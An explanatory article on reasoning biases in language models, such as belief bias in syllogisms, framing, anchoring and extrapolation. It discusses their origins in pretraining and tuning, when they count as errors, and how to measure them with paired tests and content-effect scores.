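# Removing reasoning biases from language models, and what their origin implies

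## Reasoning biases and how a language model is trained

A reasoning bias is a systematic departure of a model's answers from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistency across equivalent wordings. Psychologists have studied similar departures in people, called cognitive biases, for more than half a century. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote and show many of the same biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models.

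### A believable mistake

Consider an argument with two premises: no dogs are cats, and no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow. The premises put dogs and canines outside the class of cats and leave open how dogs and canines relate to each other. Replace "canines" with "parrots" and the same form leads from true premises to the false conclusion that some dogs are parrots. Now take another argument: all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats. The conclusion is absurd and the argument is valid, because any canine would have to be a cat and a dog at once. (At least one canine must exist, as traditional logic assumes.)

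Both arguments come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), who built 1,280 of these two-premise arguments, or syllogisms, and asked models whether each was valid. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did well when logic and common knowledge agreed and much worse when they conflicted.

| Argument | Conclusion | Correct when answering directly | Correct when reasoning step by step |
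|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | Believable | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% |

When answering directly, the model accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and rejected almost 40% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. The test set uses the same 64 logical forms for believable and unbelievable conclusions, so harder logic cannot explain the difference. People make the same mistake. In a classic experiment described in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

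Step-by-step reasoning closed most of the gap, and with it the newer Qwen3-14B scored above 92% in all four groups. However, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) documents step-by-step answers that still reach the wrong verdict because the model treats a plausible conclusion as proven.

A bias of this kind has three parts. The trigger is a feature of the prompt that should not affect the answer, here the believability of the conclusion. The shift is a change in the answers, in a consistent direction, whenever the trigger is present. A model that misjudged a third of all syllogisms regardless of their subject would be bad at logic, but it would not have this bias. The standard is what determines the correct answer, here the rules of validity.

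Some researchers define reasoning bias more strictly than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, use the term only for tasks whose correct answer can be computed. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requires only that an irrelevant feature of the prompt shift the answer, in either direction. This wider definition proved useful because, across seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, only one of the six biases tested ran in the human direction. That was anchoring, a pull towards a number mentioned earlier. Framing reliably ran the opposite way, although the evidence on each bias is thin because each had only five test items. By this definition, a language model can be biased without copying the human bias of the same name. Researchers also often disagree about which standard should apply.

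### The biases that recur

The **content effect** is the influence of how believable the subject matter is on judgements that should depend only on logical form. When the task is to judge arguments, psychologists also call it belief bias. The effect appears in syllogisms and also in the Wason selection task, where participants see four cards and must choose which to turn over to check a rule. People do badly with a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues found the same advantage for realistic rules in several language models from 2022 and 2023. In 2026, a contest at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tests for language software, extended the study of the effect to twelve languages by having systems judge syllogisms by form.

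**Framing effect.** A framing effect is a change of choice when the same options are described in different words. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives models a pair of questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for people. In the first, you have just received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of winning another $1,000. In the second, you have just received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 at equal odds. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and gamble in the second. Neither choice is an error by itself, but switching is inconsistent because the final amounts and odds are the same in both questions.

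Malberg and colleagues test for anchoring by asking a model, in the role of a marketing manager, what share of a budget to allocate to a promotion. The control version asks only this, while the other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If the model's answer is closer to 87% in the second version, it has anchored on a number that is irrelevant to the right budget.

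**Extrapolation bias.** A forecaster with this bias projects recent trends too far forward. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave Qwen3-32B series of numbers that followed the rule

x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

where μ is a constant, ε_t is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of each value persists into the next. When ρ is 0 the past tells a forecaster nothing about the next step, and the best forecast is simply the average. The model overreacted at every value of ρ, and most of all at 0. There, for each point by which it raised its forecast, the outcome fell about 0.46 points short on average. A rational forecaster's errors would show no such pattern. Human subjects in an earlier experiment with the same design also overreacted most where the past was least informative.

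**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to favour an existing belief over new evidence. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a fever and a sore throat who assumes it is flu. The patient would show the bias by asking for flu medicine after the doctor mentions signs of strep, even though the doctor cannot be sure yet. Recent models still show this bias. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models revise conclusions when contrary evidence arrives, found a statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, with GPT-5.1 among the models affected.

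A model shows **cue-induced bias** when an irrelevant hint makes it switch from a right answer to a wrong one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by adding a sentence such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" to a multiple-choice question. It counts a case only if the model answers correctly without the sentence and picks C with it, which excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Other cues include wrongly labelled examples and a fake earlier reply attributed to the model.

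Social stereotypes differ from reasoning biases, and researchers have studied them for longer and in far more depth. A model that assumes a nurse is a woman has a bias about groups of people, and the usual complaint is unfair treatment. The two categories overlap somewhat. Huang and colleagues count stereotyping among their four families of cognitive bias, because when a question gives too little information to answer, "cannot be determined" is the correct response. Work on stereotypes matters for reasoning biases mainly where it tests a correction method that might also work on them.

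### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can introduce biases in a different way. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, typically tens of terabytes of web pages, books and articles. Nobody labels the examples, because the text itself contains the correct next token. The result is a base model, which continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

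Any pattern that helps with prediction can end up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model could pick up its extrapolation bias from financial journalism, analysts' commentary and investment forums, which are full of writers who project a company's recent fortunes forward. Lampinen and colleagues describe two routes for the content effect. A model may copy mistakes from its training text, which includes some of people's bad reasoning about unbelievable premises. It may also learn the effect from text that contains no mistakes. Most writing describes believable situations, so relying on believability usually helps a model predict the next word, but it can cause errors on logic puzzles. Taking faulty arguments out of the training text would therefore block only the first route.

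Some biases may come from the design of the network rather than from any training data. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) list design as a separate cause in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. In the usual design, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which may make a model sensitive to the order of information regardless of the text it was trained on.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. People wrote many of those responses, and some involve judgements and decisions, so the examples could introduce new biases. They could also just bring out biases the model already had. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes a latent bias, a tendency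 acquired in pretraining, from an observed bias, which appears in the model's answers. A base model that barely answers the question will show little bias on a test, but the same tendency may become visible once tuning has taught it to choose an option. The paper adds chance as another possible cause, because two tuning runs on identical data can give different bias scores when the examples come in a different order.

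The next stage is preference tuning, in which people, or automated systems standing in for them, compare a model's responses, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters have biases too, and a rater who believes that rising shares keep rising may reward forecasts that agree. Huang and colleagues also attribute to this stage a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose the first option 77 to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

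Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power make its beliefs more accurate. On questions about preferences, such as the gambles above, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus matched the human majority on four of six questions, and the older Claude 2 on one. On questions about beliefs, where probability theory fixes the answer, larger and newer models gave less human-like answers and were more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, and Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Bini and colleagues did not test their explanation, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

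Many developers now also train models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, which can introduce a bias of its own. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models, including two pairs that developers had tuned from a shared base. One test argument starts from the premise that 2 + 2 is not 5 and concludes that, if it is 5, a blue car is standing outside. This is valid in classical logic, but hardly anyone would accept it in conversation. The reasoning models accepted arguments of this form nearly every time. Their non-reasoning counterparts, when told to reason step by step, often stayed closer to everyday judgement on the patterns where logic and ordinary usage differ. The models in each pair had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from what the developers did afterwards.

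### Four places to intervene

One can try to correct a bias in the prompt, in the activations, in the weights or in the pretraining data.

Changing the prompt is the easiest option and the only one available to someone who uses a model through a company's website. The user might ask for step-by-step reasoning, warn the model about the bias or show it a few correct examples. Activation steering changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A researcher adds a vector to them to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. The weights don't change, and the effect stops when the researcher removes the vector. This method requires access to the model's internals, so it is limited to a developer's own model or one with published weights.

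Changing a model's weights requires more training. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples, such as forecasting problems with the rational forecast as the target. A common, inexpensive method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, typically under 1% of the model's size. Gao and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on their LoRA fine-tuning. Altering the pretraining data changes the earliest stage of training, but almost no one can afford it, because the developer has to pretrain the model again, which costs millions of dollars for a leading model.

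These four points do not imply that a bias from pretraining needs a remedy that reaches deep into the model, or that a bias from later tuning needs only a light one. Gao and colleagues argue that prompts fail to remove extrapolation bias because it sits in the parameters, which rewording a prompt does not change. But every prompt acts on fixed parameters, and prompts often change a model's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues found a strong content effect in Chinchilla, a base model with no post-training, on simple inferences about which of two things is bigger. A few worked examples in the prompt brought it close to perfect accuracy on these inferences, but examples helped only a little on harder tasks such as syllogisms.

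Huang and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt greatly reduced the habit of picking the first option, which they attribute to post-training, but slightly worsened biases of judgement such as anchoring. This difference may come from the biases' origins, but it could equally reflect how easy each bias is to describe in an instruction, because they took the origin of each family of biases from earlier literature and did not trace it in the models they tested. The evidence on origins varies with the bias. Itzhak and colleagues trace a broad set of cognitive biases mainly to pretraining, whereas Gupta and colleagues find that four of five base models hardly ever follow the cues that sway their tuned versions. It is still unclear whether the stage at which a bias arose decides which fix will work. If it does, a developer could trace a bias first and then choose the easiest remedy that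 works on it. Otherwise, the developer would have to test each remedy on each bias.

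## Deciding whether a bias is an error

Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to decide whether the bias needs one. Every correction moves a model towards some standard, and psychologists have disagreed for fifty years about which standards apply to human judgement. Their arguments carry over only partly to language models, because some of the best reasons for excusing biases in people don't hold for models.

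### The case for correction

Kahneman and Tversky started the argument in 1974 with a paper on three shortcuts in human judgement: anchoring, availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) and representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype). Lieder (2020), who disputes their conclusion, credits them with showing that people systematically violate the rules of logic and probability theory.

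These rules are norms of coherence, which require people's judgements to fit together but don't restrict what people want. The framing effect violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the options must lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman thought this principle "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" in theories of choice. Yet people are more likely to accept a treatment if they hear that 80% of patients survive for five years than if they hear that 20% die within five years. We can object that the wording should not decide the matter without knowing whether the treatment is a good idea, and the same objection applies to an investor choosing a fund.

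Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on the best-known problem of this kind. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people die for certain under the first. Each model switched programmes between the two versions when first tested, as most people do. Only an updated Bard, retested in August 2023, chose consistently. The models also wrote long, faulty justifications for their choices, and Talboy and Fuller fear that these will make users trust the models more.

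They also worry that a doctor who ignores how rare a disease is will read too much into a positive test and may order treatment the patient doesn't need. When Talboy and Fuller gave Bard a breast-screening problem with the numbers taken out, it put the chance that a woman with a positive result had cancer at 80%. That figure matches how often the test detects cancer in women who have it, which is a different quantity.

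A tester can also pick the wrong standard. Talboy and Fuller described a shy, helpful man called Steve and asked which of five occupations he was likely to have. All three models chose librarian. They counted this as a bias because, without figures for each occupation, they considered all five equally likely. Probability theory does not support that. The right answer depends on how many people do each job and how well the description fits them, and a model trained on much of the web has some information about both. "Librarian" may well be wrong, because librarians are few, but training the model to answer "equally likely" would teach it another wrong answer.

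### What a choice of words gives away

Description invariance has a weakness of its own, according to Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, so that each is true whenever the other is, and still tell a listener different things, because a speaker chose one of them. Suppose a speaker who can use wording A or wording B is more likely to use A when some condition C holds:

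P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

Hearing A then raises the odds that C is true, and hearing B lowers them, so

P(C | A) > P(C | B)

If a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent wordings reveals information relevant to the decision, a rational listener should respond differently to them. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) therefore replaces logical equivalence with a condition it introduces, information equivalence, which two wordings meet only if the choice between them reveals no such information.

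Their experiments suggest that ordinary wordings often fail this condition. In one, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. When three rolls came up black, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tend to mention whatever exceeds their expectations, and listeners pick up on this. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one. When asked for a half-empty cup, they handed over the one that had started full more often than when asked for a half-full one. By the same logic, a doctor who quotes a mortality rate hints that it is high for this kind of treatment, and a patient who doesn't know the usual rate has a reason to hesitate.

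This defence works best for descriptions of a single option. For choices between a sure thing and a gamble, such as the disease problem, Sher and McKenzie write that they do not know whether the leaked information matters. In a preliminary experiment, 81% of people who preferred the sure programme described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Fisher gives a different defence, that subjects may not recognise that two descriptions are equivalent, in which case responding to them differently need not be irrational.

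A model that advises people in conversation can use this kind of information too. A user who writes that "the surgeon says one in five patients die" passes on the surgeon's emphasis along with the number. But the emphasis carries no information if hospital software fills in the same template for every treatment, and little if a seller chose it to persuade, since any butcher would rather advertise beef as 75% lean than as 25% fat. Even when the wording is informative, Sher and McKenzie's evidence supports only the direction of the shift, not its size. A framing effect is therefore clearly an error when nobody chose the words, or when the model already has the figures it would otherwise infer from them.

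### Shortcuts, limited time and doubtful premises

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long defended mental shortcuts. In his view, called ecological rationality, a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it, and a simple rule can work well in a complex or uncertain one. The researchers Fabi and Hagendorff went further in 2022 and proposed deliberately building cognitive biases into algorithms to speed up machine decisions. Talboy and Fuller reject that proposal, using the misdiagnosed patient as their example. By Gigerenzer's standard, whether a shortcut helps a machine depends on the task. In the number series that Gao and colleagues used to test extrapolation, repeating the latest value is close to the best forecast when ρ, the share of each value that persists, is near 1, but a poor one when ρ is 0. The model's error is using the shortcut on the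 wrong series.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defend shortcuts by treating human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. On their account of anchoring, a person estimating an unfamiliar quantity starts from some number and adjusts it in steps. Each step tends to improve the estimate but takes time, so the person stops when another step would improve it too little to justify the time. The estimate therefore remains biased towards the starting number. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this in two experiments. People adjusted less when taking time was penalised more heavily and adjusted more when mistakes were, whether they or the experimenters had supplied the anchor. Both changes fit the theory, although a merely careless person would also try harder when mistakes were penalised more.

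The argument assumes that whoever saves the effort also suffers from the mistake. With a language model, the developer often saves computing time while a patient or an investor suffers from the wrong answer. A model that answers directly also cannot adjust its estimate for longer when a question is hard, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for easy and hard questions. Anchoring in such a model may still be a by-product of something useful, but the argument that justifies it in people doesn't apply.

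Prior belief has a stronger claim to count. If the premises of an argument guarantee its conclusion, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are, and so

P(premises) ≤ P(conclusion)

If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats. But anyone who thinks it almost impossible that a dog is a cat must think it at least as unlikely that both premises are true, so they are right not to believe the conclusion. People are rarely certain of their premises in everyday life, and Lampinen and colleagues note that some accounts treat human biases as broadly rational under a model of the world that differs from the experimenter's.

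This defence does not apply to their own experiment, because the instructions told people and models to assume the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion followed. Doubts about the premises are irrelevant to that task, and anyone who answers "invalid" because the conclusion is absurd is answering a different question.

### People and models on the same problems

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to 625 people and five language models: Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned version of the larger PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

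In the easiest task, the participant completes an inference such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…". Neither people nor models were significantly less accurate when the logical answer contradicted common knowledge (p > 0.2 in every test). However, Chinchilla did badly on these problems when the prompt contained no instructions, which shows how much a measured bias can depend on the set-up.

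On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and believability agreed (p ≤ 0.01 in each case). Most of the loss in accuracy came from believable conclusions, which people and models tended to accept whether or not they were valid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, logic had more influence on the answers of people and three of the models. The answers of Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 depended mostly on believability in both cases.

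People did no better than chance overall on the Wason selection task. Lampinen and colleagues recruited another 360 participants and offered them £0.50 for a correct answer, but the payment made no significant difference. Only the slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, but two models' advantage with realistic rules was not statistically significant (p ≤ 0.08).

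On the two easier tasks, models also tended to make mistakes on the same problems as people, and they were less confident on problems that took people longer. Instruction tuning made no consistent difference to the content effect, which suggests that the effect was already present after pretraining. But the resemblance between models and people cannot settle whether the effect is an error. If the task is to judge validity, both are wrong when they accept an invalid argument because it is believable.

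Models also make many mistakes that people do not. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models from 2023 twelve classic problems, ten times each, and checked whether the wrong answers were the ones people usually give. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but another 44.1% were wrong in some other way. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the figures were 16.7% and 60.8%. Some answers contained bad arithmetic or steps that did not follow, and in others the reasoning was right but the final answer contradicted it. Models often gave different answers to the same question across runs. Three of the problems also had simplified versions, which people find easier, but only one of these helped most of the models.

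These answers are errors by any standard, but most are not biases, because they have no consistent direction. A correction aimed at the human bias would not change them. A biased answer also does not prove that the model lacks an ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that people often judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, and that psychologists attribute this to people using a different rule of thumb in some situations, not to an inability to judge such probabilities. When a model's bias arises this way, the useful correction gets the model to use an ability it already has.

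### Preferences and beliefs

A miscalculated probability is wrong whoever makes it, but a taste for risk is not. Bini and colleagues kept the two apart. They put six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs to twelve models, 100 times each, and classed every answer as rational, human-like or neither. The largest recent model in each of four families gave these results:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
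|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Statistical tests across all four model families found significant trends towards human-like preferences and rational beliefs in newer models, and towards rational beliefs in larger models. The rise in human-like preferences with model size was not significant.

The gain in rational beliefs had limits. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to rational when they forecast the next value of a number series, while smaller models from the same families projected recent values too far forward. When asked to forecast five steps ahead, the large models also projected recent values too far forward, as people do. Telling them the rule behind the series made their next-step forecasts worse.

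For beliefs, the standard is Bayes' rule, which hardly anyone would dispute on questions like these. For preferences, Bini and colleagues use expected utility theory, in which a person attaches a utility u to each level of wealth and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, one about a $1,000 gift and the other about a $2,000 gift, the sure option is worth u(1,500) and the gamble is worth ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000), leaving aside any other wealth. The theory therefore requires a person to make the same choice in both questions. They should take the sure money if each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before, and gamble if it matters more.

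Bini and colleagues nevertheless count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure option twice. They classify a model that gambles twice as "neither", although it is just as consistent. Their standard therefore requires caution as well as coherence. Economists usually assume a preference for caution, but it is not logically required.

Even switching between the two questions has defenders, since some people do mind losing $500 more than they enjoy gaining it. A model that advises such a person about savings should take that into account rather than apply its own attitude to risk, whether it learned that attitude from human raters or from an economics textbook. For preferences, a developer can fairly require a model to be consistent and to follow the wishes of the person it is working for, but there is no right level of risk tolerance to train into it.

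### A valid conclusion that nobody should accept

In the syllogism tests, a model makes an error when world knowledge affects its judgement of whether an argument is valid. Ignoring world knowledge can also be an error. Suppose that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. A standard rule of logic (P or Q; not Q; therefore P) implies that she is in Stockholm, but anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden would reject that conclusion. In three small studies, with 28 to 80 participants each, people generally refused to draw such conclusions.

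*RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2024) pairs each of 12,800 such arguments with an ordinary one that differs in a single term. If Germany replaces Sweden, for example, the conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm is reasonable. A model gets a pair right only if it rejects the absurd conclusion and accepts the ordinary one, so random guessing scores 25%. Of the seven models tested, only Llama-3-8B scored above 60%. Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o accepted every ordinary conclusion but were among the worst at rejecting the absurd ones, and Gemma got only 7% of the pairs right. Both models applied the rule regardless of what the sentences were about, which is what someone trying to remove the content effect would want.

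Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Chan and colleagues asked, among other wordings, whether the premises "entail" the conclusion. In classical logic they do, so GPT-4o's "yes" is correct by that standard. Chan and colleagues instead score the models against what a knowledgeable person would accept. They also asked whether the conclusion was correct in light of common knowledge, and presented the second premise as an established fact. Most models improved, but scores still ranged only from 31% to 69%. That result is harder to excuse, because the models were now plainly being asked for the truth.

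Chan and colleagues warn that using formal logic to improve a model's reasoning could move it further from human judgement. Ozeki and colleagues found something similar when reasoning models accepted the argument that if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is standing outside. So a developer should aim for a model that judges form when the user asks about form and otherwise uses its background knowledge, rather than one that always ignores content.

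### Models that stand in for people

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants, to test a survey or simulate how customers would react to a price. For these uses, the right answer is the one people would give, mistakes included. Removing the framing effect from a model would make it worse at predicting how voters would respond to two wordings of a ballot question.

A model left as it is may not simulate people well, because its biases may differ from theirs. Most of the mistakes that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi recorded were not human-like. In Kraishan's tests, framing moved the models in the opposite direction from people. When Bini and colleagues told their models to answer as ordinary retail investors, the share of rational answers on preferences fell by about four percentage points, but there was no significant effect on beliefs. The models still estimated probabilities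 better than the investors they were supposed to imitate. Models may also reproduce people's average answer but miss the variation between people. Anyone who wants a realistic simulation has to check it against human data, and may need to add some biases as well as keep others.

### Three questions to ask

A developer can settle most cases by asking whether there is an agreed right answer, whether the task is about form or truth, and who would be harmed by a mistake. If there is no agreed answer, the person who would be harmed has the best claim to set the standard. The severity of the harm also determines how much effort a correction is worth. For example, saving a fraction of a cent in computing time does not justify a shortcut whose errors harm patients.

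| Task | Agreed right answer? | Form or truth? | Who bears the cost? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a syllogism is valid | Yes, by the rules of logic | Form | The user who relies on the verdict | Remove the content effect |
| Forecasting a series whose rule is known | Yes, the best forecast under that rule | Truth | The investor | Remove the extrapolation bias |
| Working out where Anne is | Yes, if the question is clear | Truth, unless the user asks about validity | The user | Keep the use of world knowledge |
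| Comparing treatments in a standard template | Partly: the same facts should lead to the same advice | Truth | The patient | Remove the framing effect |
| Choosing between a sure sum and a gamble | Only that choices should be consistent | Neither | The client | Make choices consistent and ask the client about risk |
| Predicting how people will answer a survey | Yes, what people actually say | Truth about people | Whoever acts on the prediction | Keep or add human biases |

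A general-purpose chatbot may be given all six tasks in a day. An instruction in the prompt can apply to one task at a time, but fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses for every task. A developer who trains a model to ignore content in syllogisms therefore also has to check whether it still answers that Anne cannot be in Stockholm.

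## Measuring a bias before trying to remove it

Developers who have decided that a bias is an error need to measure it before changing anything, because they can't judge a fix without a baseline. The choice of measure matters because some published scores improve when a model stops answering or starts giving the same answer to every question.

### The same scenario with and without the trigger

Most tests use a paired design. The tester writes two versions of a scenario, a control without the trigger and a treatment with it, and gives each to the model separately. The versions are otherwise identical, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the trigger.

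Malberg and colleagues built 30,000 of these pairs, 1,000 for each of 30 biases. They wrote two templates per bias by hand, with gaps that GPT-4o filled to suit 200 management scenarios, such as an operations manager deciding whether to continue a drug trial. They put the same text in any gap that both versions shared. In the anchoring item, GPT-4o had to describe the budget decision without using numbers, so that the 87% in the treatment question was the only figure in the story. The tested model then chose one of eleven options from 0% to 100%. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, they reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

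Measuring some biases requires swapping a detail between two versions of a question instead of adding a sentence to one. The test for status-quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place, labels a different option as the current arrangement in each version. A model shows the bias if its choice follows the label.

The bias score compares the two answers:

m = k · (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

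Here a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, y₁ and y₂ are reference points, and k is 1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the distance between the answer and its reference point did not change. For the anchoring item, suppose both reference points are the anchor, 87%. A model that chooses 50% in the control and 70% after reading the anchor has moved from 37 points away to 17, so it scores (37 − 17) / 37 = 0.54. If it drops from 50% to 30%, it has moved away from the anchor and scores (37 − 57) / 57 = −0.35.

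Dividing by the larger distance keeps the score within bounds but exaggerates small changes close to the reference point. A model that moves from 90% to 80% has shifted by only one option but scores (3 − 7) / 7 = −0.57, so the raw answers are worth keeping too.

Across the 20 models, the anchoring score averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. The average over all 30 biases was only 0.13, partly because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. For example, the disposition effect, which in people is a habit of selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost, averaged −0.69. Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancellation and gives 0.36, but it also counts inconsistency as bias. A program that picked options at random averaged 0 with the signs and 0.54 without them, which is higher than any of the real models. A fix that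 only made a model more consistent would therefore appear to have reduced its bias.

A score also depends on how well the control and treatment versions match. Information bias, the habit of asking for information that could not change the decision, had the highest average score of the 30 biases, at 0.54. But in the control the model is asked how confident it is about going ahead, while in the treatment it is asked whether it needs more information first. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests would therefore score high on this test even if it had no particular tendency to seek useless information.

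### Four groups of syllogisms

The content effect needs a different layout, because each syllogism has a right answer. Validity and plausibility again divide the arguments into four groups, or cells. Suppose a model has these accuracies:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 60% |
| Invalid | 50% | 90% |

With equal numbers in each cell, overall accuracy is 73.75%. A model with no content effect would have the same overall accuracy if it scored 73.75% in every cell, so researchers add a second measure, though they do not all use the same one.

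In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) measure the content effect as the average of two differences in accuracy. The first is between plausible and implausible arguments overall, which in the example is 2.5 points (72.5% and 75%). The second is between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, which is 45 points for plausible arguments and 30 for implausible ones, or 37.5 on average. The content effect is therefore 20 points.

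The 2.5 is small because it pools valid and invalid arguments, on which the bias has large, opposite effects that mostly cancel. This model is too ready to accept plausible arguments, which helps it on the valid ones and hurts it on the invalid ones.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* avoids this by grouping the cells according to whether logic and belief agree. The model's average accuracy is 92.5% where they agree (valid plausible and invalid implausible arguments) and 55% in the other two cells, where they conflict. We call this 37.5-point difference the belief gap. The paper multiplies overall accuracy by one minus the gap to get a "bias-penalised accuracy", here 73.75 × 0.625 = 46.1.

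Task 11 of the 2026 SemEval contest uses the name "content effect" for a third calculation. The task had four parts. In the first, systems judged whether English syllogisms were valid. In the second, they also had to pick out the relevant premises from a set that included irrelevant ones. The other two parts repeated these tasks in twelve languages, with training examples only in English. To calculate the content effect, the organisers compare plausible with implausible arguments separately among valid and invalid ones, so the errors cannot cancel. In the example, the differences are 35 points for valid arguments and 40 for invalid ones, or 37.5 on average. The comparison between valid and invalid arguments is the same as before and also gives 37.5, so the content effect is 37.5. The same model therefore has a content effect of 20 or 37.5, depending on the definition.

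The organisers first announced that they would rank systems by accuracy divided by content effect, a ratio that has no value when the content effect is zero. The final ranking used a combined score:

CS = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points. A system with no content effect scores its full accuracy. A content effect of 1 divides the accuracy by about 1.7, and one of 37.5 divides it by about 4.7, so the first point lowers the score far more than any later one. In the two parts with irrelevant premises, the formula replaces accuracy with the average of accuracy and a score for picking the right premises.

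### When a fix looks good on one measure and bad on another

Of three hypothetical fixes for the model in the example, the first makes it answer "valid" to everything. The second makes it guess at random, so it gets half of each cell right. The third is a real improvement, with accuracies of 90% on valid plausible arguments, 85% on valid implausible ones, 80% on invalid plausible ones and 90% on invalid implausible ones.

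| | Before | Always "valid" | Random guessing | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.75 | 50 | 50 | 86.25 |
| Content effect (Valentino and colleagues) | 20 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Content effect (SemEval) | 37.5 | 50 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Belief gap | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Bias-penalised accuracy | 46.1 | 50 | 50 | 79.8 |
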